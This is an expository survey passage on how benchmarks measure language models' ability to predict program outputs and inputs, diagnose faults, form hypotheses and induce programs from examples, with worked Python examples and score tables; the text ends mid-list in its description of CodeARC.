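*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026), by researchers at the company Intent Computing, the University of Illinois and Georgia Tech, presents a benchmark in which models had no tools. This restriction matters because in *Codoku* (2026) an agent that could run code solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks.

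There are 400 cases, which come from 371 programs in Python and C++. Most of the programs are competition solutions, which account for 340 cases. Another 30 cases use textbook algorithms, and the last 30 are different inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a library for working with graphs. Each case has four tasks:

- predict the output for an input that gives a short run
- predict the output of the same program for an input that gives a longer run
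- give the values of certain variables at a checkpoint inside a loop, during the longer run
- give the values of the same variables just after the loop ends

The worked example in the paper is a competition problem about NAND, an operation on two bits that gives 0 only if both are 1. The program receives a string of 0s and 1s. It counts how many of the string's substrings come to 1 when NAND combines their digits from left to right. A shorter version, with clearer variable names, looks like this:

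```python
zeros = ones = total = 0
for digit in S:
    if digit == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
print(total)
```

After each character, `zeros` and `ones` hold the numbers of substrings ending there that come to 0 and to 1, and `total` adds up the second number. The short input is 00110, which takes five steps:

| Character | zeros | ones | total |
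|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The output is 9. The long input is 01 repeated 501 times, and its output is 251502. At the checkpoint, after 501 of the 1,002 characters, `total` is 63250 and `ones` is 500. A model that ran one step too far would answer 63252 and 2. After the loop, `total` is 251502 and `ones` is 2.

A reader can find these numbers without following all 1,002 steps. After one repetition of 01, `total` is 2, after two it is 6, and after three it is 12. After m repetitions it is m(m + 1), so after 501 it is 501 × 502 = 251502. Proving this formula from the code is deduction, while assuming that the pattern in the first few values continues is induction. Both give the same answer, so even a perfect score on the long run would not show which one a model had used.

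The team tested seven settings of four models. The table gives the percentage of completed answers that were correct:

| Model and reasoning setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | Inside loop | After loop | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 | 63.8 |
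| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| GLM 5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 | 55.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |

Models with similar scores on short runs can differ widely on other tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 1.5 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on short runs, but almost 24 points behind on the values after the loop. On the NetworkX routine, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of 120 tasks right, and no other model or reasoning setting got any.

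GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 50 points lower with reasoning turned off, even though "off" was OpenAI's minimal setting. Under the prompt, replies had to contain only the answer, so a model without reasoning had little room to work anything out. The team had no data on how much computation each company's settings used, so the size of the drop can't be compared between models.

Across 2,397 pairs of Python tasks with identical code, moving from the short input to the long one turned 528 correct answers into wrong ones and only 147 wrong answers into correct ones. This doesn't establish that longer runs cause more mistakes, because the inputs also differ in other ways. In the NAND example, the short string has repeated digits while the long one alternates, so the program takes its branches in a different pattern. The long run also involves much larger numbers, and the model has to keep track of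 its position in a string of 1,002 characters. Any of these differences could cause an error. A better control would keep the pattern of branches the same and change only the number of repetitions, though even then the numbers would often grow.

The checkpoint tasks change still more, because they add code to the program and require several values in a set format. When the team adjusted for the type of task, the model setting, the program's source and the most data it held at once, doubling the number of steps raised the odds of an error by only about 5%, and the confidence interval included no effect. The estimate rose to about 20% when they added a third, closely related measure, so it isn't very stable.

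A small pilot suggests that the models often fail at carrying out a derivation rather than at finding one. GPT-5.6 Sol received a true statement about how each of 12 difficult programs behaves, such as a formula linking one step to the next. Its correct answers rose from 24 to 26 out of 36 when it gave only the output, but stayed at 24 when it also wrote an explanation. In some explanations, the model stated the formula correctly and then made an arithmetic or copying mistake.

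Training a model on records of programs running can help it predict the output of short functions. Meta trained its Code World Model on records of Python programs running line by line. In a test with a smaller version, this raised accuracy on CRUXEval outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, were nearly the same without the records (18.6%) and with them (18.4%). *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports 85.0% on CRUXEval outputs for Code World Model. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of its wrong predictions, so many of its remaining errors may come from handling text.

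### Tracing code the models wrote themselves

Gao and colleagues tested whether models that can write a correct program can also predict its output. They used GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two reasoning settings of OpenAI's o1. Each model wrote solutions to problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, and the researchers kept only the problems that all five had solved, 152 from HumanEval and 328 from LiveCodeBench. Each model then had to predict the outputs of its own code and of the others' code, using a chain of thought.

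| Model | Own code, HumanEval | Own code, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.3 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1 | 57.3 |
| o1, low | 96.1 | 61.6 |
| o1, high | 97.4 | 64.0 |

In one case, DeepSeek-V3 mispredicted the output of a function it had written to count the numbers in a list that are greater than 10 and begin and end with an odd digit. For [71, -2, -33, 75, 21, 19], the function returns 3, but the model answered 4 because it counted -33. The code ignores minus signs when it looks at the digits, but it first checks that the number is greater than 10, which rules out -33.

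Gao and colleagues describe a gap of up to 44.7 points between writing code and reasoning about it, which overstates the difference. They had already removed every problem that any of the models failed to solve, so the score for writing was bound to be 100%. To get credit for reasoning, a model also had to predict the output of every test for a problem, with an average of 6.9 tests on HumanEval and 14.6 on LiveCodeBench. If errors were independent, a model that got 97% of individual outputs right would get 15 in a row right only about 63% of the time. But the extra tests don't explain most of the drop in scores from HumanEval to LiveCodeBench. On the same assumption, they would have lowered o1's 97.4% only to about 95%.

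The models did worse on each other's code than on their own. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5% on its own HumanEval solutions but between 48.7% and 55.3% on the other models', although all the solutions had passed the same tests. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to a bias towards familiar ways of writing code. They had each model rewrite the others' code before tracing it, which raised DeepSeek-V3's average on that code from 52.6% to 57.9%. This gain leaves most of the gap unexplained, but rewriting sometimes changed what the code did, which would have lowered the score.

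ReMind tries to catch faulty steps in a model's trace of a program. The model writes variants of the program and traces each one. Another agent compares the traces with a chart of the paths the program can take, drawn by software from the code without running it. If a trace takes a path the chart doesn't allow, the agent sends back a correction. With high reasoning effort, o1's score on its own LiveCodeBench solutions rose from 64.0% to 80.8%. The variants alone raised it to 69.5% and the checking alone to 73.2%.

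Gao and colleagues also tried RHDA, the method from Zhao and colleagues. On HumanEval, it helped DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.4% with RHDA and 84.2% with a plain chain of thought. Splitting a program into steps for a model may help little once the model has learned to do this itself.

### Code from real projects

HumanEval and competition problems are still unlike most of the code programmers work on. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 problems from earlier benchmarks and popular Python projects, and measured nine kinds of complexity, such as nested loops and calls to outside libraries. They classed a problem as complex if it was in the top quarter on at least six measures, and as simple if it was in the bottom quarter on at least six. None of the problems from earlier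 tests of code reasoning, including CRUXEval, qualified as complex.

They tested five models, each with more and less reasoning, on 500 of the problems. They also used 200 of these to test whether the models could predict which branches a program takes and what values its loops go through. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Task | Simple code | Complex code |
|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | 72.3 | 36.1 |
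| Input prediction | 65.6 | 28.2 |
| Branch prediction | 71.5 | 22.9 |
| Loop prediction | 41.1 | 20.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro did best in both main tasks. With high reasoning, it correctly predicted 44.4% of outputs and 34.0% of inputs on complex code.

Some of this difficulty has little to do with deduction. Real programs often return objects with many named parts, and the model has to write all of them in the right form. Liu and colleagues therefore included a template in the prompt with the values left blank. When they removed it, the average score for predicting the outputs of complex code fell from 39.0% to 23.6% for the five models with more reasoning. A model can also be marked wrong for using the wrong data type. An early version of Code World Model followed one program correctly but answered with the number 0 instead of the text "0".

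More reasoning raised scores by only about 5 points on average, far less than in the October 2026 benchmark. The gain was probably smaller because Liu and colleagues told every model to work step by step, so even models with reasoning turned off could write out their working.

On complex code, giving credit for each correct part of an answer raised the average score only from 36.1% to 40.2% for predicting outputs, but from 28.2% to 60.8% for predicting inputs. The models often got most of an input right but a few parts wrong.

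Liu and colleagues checked predicted inputs by running the program on them. One program reads two numbers, a and b, and starts a counter at a. It then sets s equal to a and, while s is at least b, repeatedly adds 1 to the counter and subtracts b − 1 from s. The recorded input was 80 and 970, and the output was 80. Four models answered 54 and 3. With that input, s starts at 54 and falls by 2 at a time, taking 26 steps to drop below 3, so the counter also ends at 80. A checker that compared their answer with the recorded input would have marked all four models wrong.

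## Abduction: finding an input or a cause that explains an output

The answer 54 and 3 was as good as the recorded 80 and 970 because the program prints 80 for both. It also prints 80 when the input is 80 followed by any larger number, so the question has infinitely many right answers. The set of all inputs that a program p maps to an output o is called the preimage of o:

p⁻¹(o) = {i : p(i) = o}

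In input prediction, a model has to find any one input that produces the given output. *CRUXEval* defines the task this way, and later work has mostly kept the rule. The training method in *Absolute Zero* (2025) compares outputs rather than inputs, because two inputs can lead to the same output. *CodeCrash* (2025) tells the model in its prompt that there may be several answers and that it should give only one, and *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (2026) asks for "one possible input".

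### Solving the running example backwards

The function f from earlier applies `rstrip("a")` and then `rstrip("e")`. To find the inputs for which it returns "xxxxaa", start from the end:

1. The last operation, `rstrip("e")`, returned "xxxxaa". The string before it was therefore "xxxxaa" followed by some number of e's, possibly none.
2. That string came out of `rstrip("a")`, so it cannot end in a. Since "xxxxaa" does end in a, at least one e must have followed it.
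3. `rstrip("a")` may have removed any number of a's from the end of the original string, or none.

The preimage is therefore "xxxxaa", then at least one e, then any number of a's. A few candidates show where its edges are:

| Input | After `rstrip("a")` | After `rstrip("e")` | In the preimage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "xxxxaae" | "xxxxaae" | "xxxxaa" | Yes |
| "xxxxaaee" | "xxxxaaee" | "xxxxaa" | Yes |
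| "xxxxaaea" | "xxxxaae" | "xxxxaa" | Yes |
| "xxxxaa" | "xxxx" | "xxxx" | No |
| "xxxxaaeae" | "xxxxaaeae" | "xxxxaaea" | No |

There is one such input with seven letters, two with eight, and in general n − 6 with n letters. GPT-4 gave the shortest, "xxxxaae", and the checker accepted it, although the recorded input was "xxxxaaee". A preimage can also be empty; for example, no string makes f return a word ending in e. Testers avoid impossible questions by running the function first and using an output it produced.

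### One possible input, or nearly any

Another function from *CRUXEval* takes a list of n numbers and adds n − 1 more to the end, each copied from somewhere in the list. The target output, [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6], has nine items, so 2n − 1 = 9 and n = 5. The function doesn't change the original items, so the input must be the first five, [2, 6, 1, 3, 1]. GPT-4 answered [2, 6, 1], for which the function returns [2, 6, 1, 6, 6].

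This function is one-to-one, meaning that no two lists give the same output. A function that returns True if a string has an even number of letters and False otherwise is at the other extreme, because half of all guesses would pass. A model can also sometimes pass by giving the target output as its guess. For example, a function that removes spaces from both ends of a string turns both " hi " and "hi" into "hi", so a model could repeat the output and be right without reading the code. This doesn't work in the running example, because f("xxxxaa") is "xxxx".

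A score for input prediction averages over all these kinds of function, and a high score is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it a model might get by guessing. A tester could estimate this by running each function on its own target output and on a few random inputs, then counting how often it returns the target.

### Whether this is abduction

Finding an input that produces a given output can be called abduction for three reasons, each weaker than it looks: the output is a fact to be explained, an input would explain it, and several inputs may be competing explanations.

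When Peirce saw a man riding under a canopy and guessed that he was the governor, he wanted to know who the man actually was, and he could have been wrong. In input prediction, the model only has to find an input that produces the given output, not necessarily the one someone actually used. Its answer amounts to the claim that f("xxxxaae") = "xxxxaa", which the checker can prove by running f on "xxxxaae".

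The idea that an input explains the output is easier to defend. A program produces its output from its input, so inferring the input from the output runs from effect to cause, as Peirce said a hypothesis should. But the inferred input would explain a real event only if the program had actually been given that input.

The weakest part of the comparison with abduction is the competition between inputs. If a program is one-to-one, only one input can produce a given output, and it follows deductively from the code and the output. If several inputs are possible, there must be a criterion for choosing between them. Zhao and colleagues say that the model should apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, and return the simplest input. But their example is a function that takes a list and adds as many items again, so the only possible input is the first half of the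 output. For their questions from *CRUXEval*, the original scoring doesn't reward a simpler input.

The simplest input may not be the best explanation. A language model wrote the functions and test inputs in *CRUXEval*. Someone who wants to test f might well double both letters, so "xxxxaaee" is a more plausible guess at the actual input than "xxxxaae", though it is longer. Harman's kind of abduction would have to weigh such considerations.

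Finding an input from an output can also be described as solving constraints backwards, rather than as abduction. The worked example in the *CodeCrash* prompt gives a function that returns x + 1 and an output of 17, and uses ordinary algebra to subtract 1 and get 16. In the backward solution of f, every step deduced something about an intermediate state. Together, the steps gave every input that produces the given output, leaving only the choice of which one to write down. So Zhao and colleagues' argument that a model doing abduction cannot deduce the program's intermediate states, and must first form an abstract idea of what the function does, does not hold in general.

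However, a program can be hard to reverse even for someone who knows all of its code. Cryptographic hash functions are public and quick to run, but they are designed to make it infeasible to find an input for a given output. Ordinary code with loops and branches can also be much harder to follow backwards than forwards. A reasoner may then have to guess an input as a hypothesis, trace it forwards and revise it, although a perfect logician would not need to. *Absolute Zero* describes abduction as resembling trial and error.

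Defenders of calling input prediction "abduction" can also appeal to Peirce's later account, which does not require comparing rival hypotheses. The input is the hypothesis, and running the program is the testing that Peirce assigned to later stages of inquiry. This defence seems to succeed, but only in the limited sense that input prediction produces a hypothesis that would account for something. For one-to-one programs, it is also hard to distinguish from deduction. A good score on input prediction is no evidence that a model can judge between explanations.

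### Scores on input prediction

Liu and colleagues tested the same models in both directions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the five settings with more reasoning:

| Model | Input, simple code | Output, simple code | Input, complex code | Output, complex code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.4 | 78.4 | 34.0 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.0 | 75.2 | 31.6 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0 | 75.6 | 30.4 | 38.4 |
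| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.6 | 73.6 | 30.8 | 37.2 |
| Code World Model | 59.2 | 69.6 | 23.6 | 34.0 |

Every model was worse at predicting inputs than outputs, even though any input that produced the given output counted as correct, while each output question had only one right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model predicting an input has to reason backwards to find a candidate and then forwards to check it. The models had particular trouble with loops and conditional statements. This fits the explanation, because a model reasoning backwards has to work out which branch the program took before it knows the values that decided it.

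The models often found valid inputs that differed from the recorded one. For example, one function from a real project splits the name of a mathematical symbol into a base, superscripts and subscripts. The recorded input was "alpha^+_1". DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "alpha_1^+", which puts the subscript first. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini answered "alpha1^+", which works because the function treats digits at the end of the base as a subscript. All three inputs give the same output.

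Models that reasoned more produced such alternatives more often, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of creativity and flexibility. But these models also found more correct inputs overall, so some increase was to be expected. The alternatives were also more common in *CRUXEval* and HumanEval than in real projects. Liu and colleagues think this is because simple functions are easier to run backwards, but it could also be because more inputs produce the same output.

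The partial scores, which gave credit for each part of an answer that matched the recorded one, need care when the answer is an input. An output that matches in six parts out of seven is nearly right, but an input that matches in six may still send the program down a different branch and explain nothing about the output.

### Diagnosing a fault

Programmers do something much closer to everyday abduction when they look for the cause of a bug. Suppose that the author of f wanted it to remove every a and e from the end of a string. A test with "xxxxaaee" expects "xxxx" but gets "xxxxaa". The failure is a real event and a surprising one, and there are at least two explanations:

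- The two operations are in the wrong order, and `rstrip("e")` should come first.
- The function removes the letters separately when it should remove them together, with `rstrip("ae")`.

Both explanations account for the failure, and either repair makes the test pass. The repairs differ on "xxxxeeaa". The original function correctly returns "xxxx" for this string, as does the version with `rstrip("ae")`, but swapping the operations gives "xxxxee". The wrong-order explanation leads to a repair that breaks a case that used to work. Unlike in input prediction, the hypotheses here have different consequences, so a further test can decide between them.

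Fault localisation, the task of finding the faulty part of a program, covers only some of this reasoning. The function f has one line of code, so both explanations would get full marks on a test that required only the faulty line. Root-cause diagnosis also involves finding what set off a failure, often in a large system where the error message appears far from the mistake. The evidence is usually incomplete, and the person investigating may not have seen all the code, so there is no preimage to compute.

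### Inferring what a proof is missing

Abduction has a longer history in tools that prove things about programs. A static analyser examines code without running it and reports possible errors, many of them false alarms. In 2012, Dillig, Dillig and Aiken, in *Automated Error Diagnosis Using Abductive Inference*, used abduction to help programmers tell false alarms from real errors. Their first example, rewritten here in Python, has an `assert` line that stops the program if its condition is false:

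```python
def foo(flag, n):        # n is a whole number, 0 or more
    k = n * n if flag else 1
    i = j = 0
    while i <= n:
        i += 1
        j += i
    assert k + i + j > 2 * n
```

The condition always holds, but the analyser can't prove it. It can establish that k is at least 0 and that i is greater than n after the loop, but it has lost information about j. The method looks for a fact that would complete the proof and finds j ≥ n. If that is true, the sum is at least 0 + (n + 1) + n, which is greater than 2n. The tool then prompts the programmer to check whether j is always at least n after the loop. It is, because j is the sum of the numbers from 1 to n + 1.

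In general, given known facts F and an outcome O, the task is to find an explanation E that meets two conditions:

- F and E together imply O.
- F and E can both be true. Otherwise E could contradict the facts, and a contradiction implies anything.

These conditions alone would permit a useless answer, since O always implies itself. Dillig and colleagues therefore gave each candidate a cost. To rule out an error, the tool assigns a cost of 1 to each value that the analyser has lost track of, and a cost equal to the number of variables in the problem to each program input. It picks the explanation with the lowest cost or, if several tie, one with no unnecessary assumptions. To confirm an error, it reverses the costs, because an unusual input is then an acceptable explanation.

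This gives a definite answer, for one purpose only, to the question Harman left open of what makes one explanation better than another. Dillig and colleagues accept that no formula can measure exactly how hard a question is for a person. In their user study, the method raised the share of reports that programmers classified correctly from 33% to 90% and cut the time per report from about five minutes to less than one minute.

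*Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, 2009; longer version 2011) uses a similar idea to infer preconditions, which are conditions that must be true before a piece of code can run safely. Suppose that a procedure `foo(x, y)` needs `x` and `y` to be linked lists (chains of memory cells that each point to the next) that share no memory. Another procedure, `p(y)`, creates a one-cell list `x` and then calls `foo(x, y)`. The analyser can establish that `x` is a list but has no information about `y`. It infers the missing fact, that `y` is a list separate from `x`, and records this as a precondition of `p`.

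Bi-abduction also works out what the call leaves alone. If p had created a second list, z, before the call, `foo` would neither need it nor touch it. The analyser therefore solves for two unknowns at once:

what is known * what is missing ⊢ what the call needs * what is left over

The star means that the facts on either side concern separate parts of memory, and ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows from the left. In the example, the missing part is the list y and the leftover part is z. Keeping track of the leftover part lets the analyser study each procedure separately and then combine the results.

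Loops require the analyser to guess a precondition by generalising from a few cases to all of them. A procedure that frees a linked list one cell at a time needs one cell to exist on its first pass, two by its second and three by its third. Without generalising, the analyser would go on adding cells for ever. It instead replaces two linked cells with "a list of some length" and adopts that as the precondition. This guess may be wrong, so a conventional analysis then checks whether the procedure is safe under it. Calcagno and colleagues describe the check as revising their work "after Induction and Abduction". They ran their tool on several large projects, including one of more than three million lines, but it could prove nothing about some of the procedures.

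Both methods are good templates for a test of abduction because the hypothesis is a general statement about a program rather than a single value, a trivial answer is easy to recognise, and software can check whether the proof succeeds.

### Rewarding variety

Two recent benchmarks grade the hypotheses of language models by more than whether they fit, though neither involves diagnosing code. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, object to Harman's definition because it leaves "best" undefined, so that benchmarks end up accepting only the one hypothesis their makers had in mind. They return to Peirce and ask a model for as many different hypotheses as it can produce. Each hypothesis is a program, and they score the set in three ways:

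- Consistency: does each program reproduce the observations?
- Generalisability: on what share of other inputs does it make any prediction at all?
- Diversity: how much do the programs disagree with one another?

Suppose that 1, 10 and 100 all become 1. A program could do this by reversing the digits, dividing the number by itself or always returning 1. A table of the three known cases also fits, but it gives no output for any other number. One measure of the diversity of a set of programs is the average number of distinct predictions they make per input. If one program turns 0, 1 and 2 into 1, 2 and 3, and another turns them into 1, 2 and 2, they agree on the first two inputs and differ on the third, so the score is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3.

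He and colleagues collected 50,340 hypotheses from nine models on 1,500 problems, and 17,835 of them fitted the observations. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, both since overtaken, did best. Showing the models more observations made the hypotheses that fitted less varied but hardly changed their share of the total.

They also report that conventional scoring rejects about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses. This is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because the hidden cases used to reject a hypothesis are further observations. A hypothesis can be reasonable before those cases are seen and still turn out to be wrong, as Peirce expected in most inquiries. The finding does show that a single pass-or-fail score combines the ability to think of good hypotheses with happening to choose the one that fits the hidden cases.

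Two of the four datasets in *GEAR*, List Functions and MiniARC, are ones that Zhao and colleagues used for induction. *GEAR* calls the task abduction because the model generates hypotheses. In Peirce's 1878 scheme it is induction, since the model infers a rule from its cases.

### Rewarding simplicity

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) rewards simple hypotheses instead. Its benchmark, InAbHyD, has more than 2,000 questions about invented kinds of creature. Each question comes from a tree of facts, such as "every gergit is a dalpist" and "Amy is a gergit". The question generator hides some of the facts and lists observations that follow from them, and the model has to supply hypotheses that explain the observations. The made-up names prevent the model from relying on what it knows about real animals.

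Some of the questions follow Peirce's bean scheme exactly. If dalpists are liquid, rainy and brown, and so is Jerry, the hypothesis is that Jerry is a dalpist. Sun and Saparov class these questions as abductive. Inferring from three rainy dalpists that all dalpists are rainy is inductive, and inferring that one kind belongs to another counts as both inductive and abductive.

They use three scores. Weak accuracy requires only that the hypotheses explain every observation. Strong accuracy requires them to match the hidden facts exactly. The third score, quality, depends on how much work each hypothesis does. If n(h) is the number of times a hypothesis h is used in deriving the observations, then:

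quality = (average n(h) for the model's hypotheses) ÷ (average n(h) for the hidden facts)

Quality is 0 if any observation remains unexplained. In one example, which uses real animals for clarity, there are three hidden facts: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy and all rodents are mammals. Each is used three times, for an average of 3. Suppose that a model proposes these five hypotheses instead:

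| Hypothesis | Times used |
|---|---|
| Fae is a tiger | 3 |
| All mammals are hairy | 3 |
| All rats are mammals | 2 |
| All squirrels are mammals | 1 |
| All cats are hairy | 1 |

The average is 10 ÷ 5 = 2, so the quality is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. The model explained everything, but it used separate claims about rats and squirrels when one claim about rodents would have been enough.

With a single hidden fact and the shallowest tree, every model scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. Deeper trees and several hidden facts made the task much harder. When the tree grew from one level to two, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for every model in that comparison except GPT-4o, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. On trees of four levels, these models all explained the full set of observations in at least 20% of cases, but they rarely found the simplest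 explanation.

A revised version of the study adds OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, which did better than the older Llama 3 70B on every measure. On shallow trees their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect, while their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the trees grew. Common mistakes included reversing a relationship, adding needless hypotheses and offering an observation as its own explanation, which is the trivial answer that Dillig and colleagues used costs to exclude.

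Sun and Saparov checked the quality score against three human judges, who chose the best of three hypotheses for each of 100 questions. The score agreed with the majority 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length. Sun and Saparov also argue that higher-quality hypotheses are more probable. However, their argument assumes that theories with fewer assumptions are more probable to begin with, which is most of what a sceptic about Occam's razor would dispute.

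The formula also doesn't penalise a hypothesis for being too broad. In one question, Sharon, Raymond and Nicole are gergits and all three are "moderate". The hidden fact is that every gergit is moderate. Every gergit is also a dalpist, so the hypothesis that every dalpist is moderate explains the same three observations. It is also used three times, so it has the same quality, and only strong accuracy would count it as wrong.

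### Could the same scoring work for code?

Weak accuracy, strong accuracy and the quality formula would add very little to the evaluation of input prediction. *CRUXEval* already checks weak accuracy. Strong accuracy would require the recorded input, so "xxxxaae" would be wrong and the longer "xxxxaaee" right. The quality formula would give every working input a score of 1, because a single input is used once to explain a single output. A tester could instead score inputs by length, which is easy for strings but less meaningful for numbers, since 7 is not clearly a simpler input than 12.

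Diagnosis suits the formula better because one bug often causes several failures. Suppose f fails three tests, with the inputs "xxxxaaee", "banae" and "sae". The hypothesis that f should remove the two letters together explains all three failures, so its n(h) is 3. A model that proposed a separate fault for each test would have an average n(h) of 1 and a quality of 1/3. To decide whether a fault explains a failure, the checker could repair the fault and rerun the test.

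Even then, the mistaken hypothesis that the two operations are in the wrong order would get full marks for quality, because swapping them also makes all three tests pass. To find the mistake, the tester would need to try the repaired function on an input the model had not seen, such as "xxxxeeaa".

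## Induction: writing a program from examples

In programming by example, a model has to write a program from input-output pairs, and the pairs alone never settle which program is right. Suppose that the hidden program is f, which removes any a's from the end of a string and then any e's. The model sees two pairs: "xxxxaaee" becomes "xxxxaa", and "bee" becomes "b". At least three simpler programs fit both:

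| Program | "xxxxaaee" | "bee" | "beea" | "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f: remove final a's, then final e's | "xxxxaa" | "b" | "b" | "t" |
| `s.rstrip("e")`: remove final e's only | "xxxxaa" | "b" | "beea" | "tea" |
| `s.replace("e", "")`: remove every e | "xxxxaa" | "b" | "ba" | "ta" |
| `s[:-2]`: drop the last two characters | "xxxxaa" | "b" | "be" | "t" |

Someone who had seen only the two pairs would have no reason to choose f, the most complicated of the four programs. Each program returns a different output for the input "beea".

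More pairs rule out these three rivals, but others remain. If the model is also shown that "banana" becomes "banan" and "tea" becomes "t", a program that removes at most one final a and then all final e's still fits every pair. Ruling it out requires an input like "beeaa". Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of pairs, because changing f's answer for one string outside the examples gives a different program that fits them just as well, and there are infinitely many such strings.

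The degenerate solution is a lookup table:

```python
def g(s):
    return {"xxxxaaee": "xxxxaa", "bee": "b"}[s]
```

This program gets both examples right and stops with an error on every other string. It contains no rule at all.

### Narrowing the choice

Testers usually rely on held-out inputs. A lookup table fails on these immediately, but a rival program that only occasionally differs from the hidden one can pass. The programs f and `s.rstrip("e")` disagree on all strings that end in "a" and no others. If the tester draws strings of random lower-case letters, each has a 1 in 26 chance of ending in "a", so the wrong program has a (25/26)⁸ ≈ 73% chance of passing eight held-out inputs. The tester would need 77 inputs to bring that chance below 5%. A single well-chosen input such as "beea" would rule out the wrong program, but the tester must already have thought of that program to choose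 it.

Held-out inputs don't help the model to choose, either. Writing `s.rstrip("e")` after seeing the two pairs would be sensible, and it would still fail.

Another remedy is to restrict the programs that a solver may write. Flash Fill, the Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column from a few examples, uses a small language made for editing text. In a language whose only command was `rstrip`, nobody could write the lookup table, and a computer could try all the short programs. But Chan and Cotterell (2026) point out in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that such a language can't express most of what Python can. If the language can't express the hidden program, no solver limited to that language will find it.

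A preference for short programs penalises long lookup tables without ruling out any program. In the example, though, it would select the wrong program, `s[:-2]`. A program's length also depends on the language, since f would be the shortest program in a language with a built-in command for it.

A softer version of this preference gives every program a probability before any examples arrive, with more for simple or familiar programs. Chan and Cotterell use a result from 1987 that combines these probabilities with random held-out inputs. Suppose that a program had probability p beforehand and agrees with the hidden program on all of N random inputs. Then, with confidence 1 − δ, the share of such inputs on which it is wrong is at most:

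(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N

With 100 inputs and 95% confidence, the limit is about 10% if p is one in a thousand and about 17% if p is one in a million. A less plausible program therefore needs more tests to reach the same limit.

Testers can also add a verbal hint, as Absolute Zero does. But if the hint were "remove the final a's, then the final e's", the model could ignore the examples altogether. *DatalogBench* (2026) gives six models verbal descriptions of tasks in Datalog, a language for querying databases by logical rules. The models wrote correct programs for about 53% of the tasks without any examples, and adding one input-output example raised the average by only six or seven percentage points. Conventional synthesisers that learned from examples alone solved at most 36.0% of the tasks, but they are a different kind of solver, so the difference can't be attributed to the description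 alone.

Examples can even make a model's programs worse when it can already solve the task without them. *FindStatBench* (2026) has 2,329 tasks from combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, each with a mathematical description and up to five examples. For several well-known constructions, models wrote perfect programs from the description alone. When five examples were added, their programs failed nearly all the hidden cases and even the examples in the prompt. The models had probably reproduced a standard algorithm when given only the description, then departed from it because of the examples. Scores on tasks like these are therefore weak evidence about induction, with or without examples.

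Finally, the tester can let the solver ask for the hidden function's output on more inputs. Asking about "beea" would distinguish all four programs in the table. Asking about "tea" would not distinguish f from `s[:-2]`, and asking about "see" would not help because all four return "s". This remedy requires something that can answer the solver's queries. It also changes what the test measures, since the solver must now be good at choosing inputs as well as at generalising from the results.

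### Proposing a rule and applying it

Early work with large language models used the examples as a filter. In Hypothesis Search (2023), Ruocheng Wang and colleagues had a model write several rules in English and turn them into Python programs. An interpreter then ran the programs on the examples to find one that fitted. This removes rules that contradict the examples, but it can't distinguish `s.rstrip("e")` from f.

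In 2023, Qiu and colleagues found that a model could write a rule that worked when an interpreter applied it, but make mistakes when applying the same rule to new inputs itself. Applying a known rule is essentially output prediction, so this was a weakness in deduction rather than induction. Programming by example partly hides this weakness because an interpreter runs the finished program. The weakness can still matter during writing, since a model without an interpreter has to trace its own program to check it against the examples.

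In *Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) tested models on lists, strings and an unusual graphics language. Models with only general training did poorly. Further training on similar problems helped a great deal, as long as the test problems resembled the training problems. Underdetermination is one possible explanation. Many programs fit the same examples, and training on one kind of problem teaches a model which of them its testers tend to choose, which is of little use when the testers' habits change.

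### CodeARC

Li and Ellis gave their models ten fixed examples and then tested the resulting programs on held-out inputs. In *CodeARC*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) objected that ten examples may be too few for a complicated function, and that a model gets no feedback when its program is wrong. Their benchmark lets the model query the function. It has 1,114 Python functions of 2 to 74 lines, taken from collections of programming problems with the descriptions removed.

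The model starts with ten pairs and can then do two things:

- It can choose an input and receive the hidden function's output, until it has seen 30 pairs in all.
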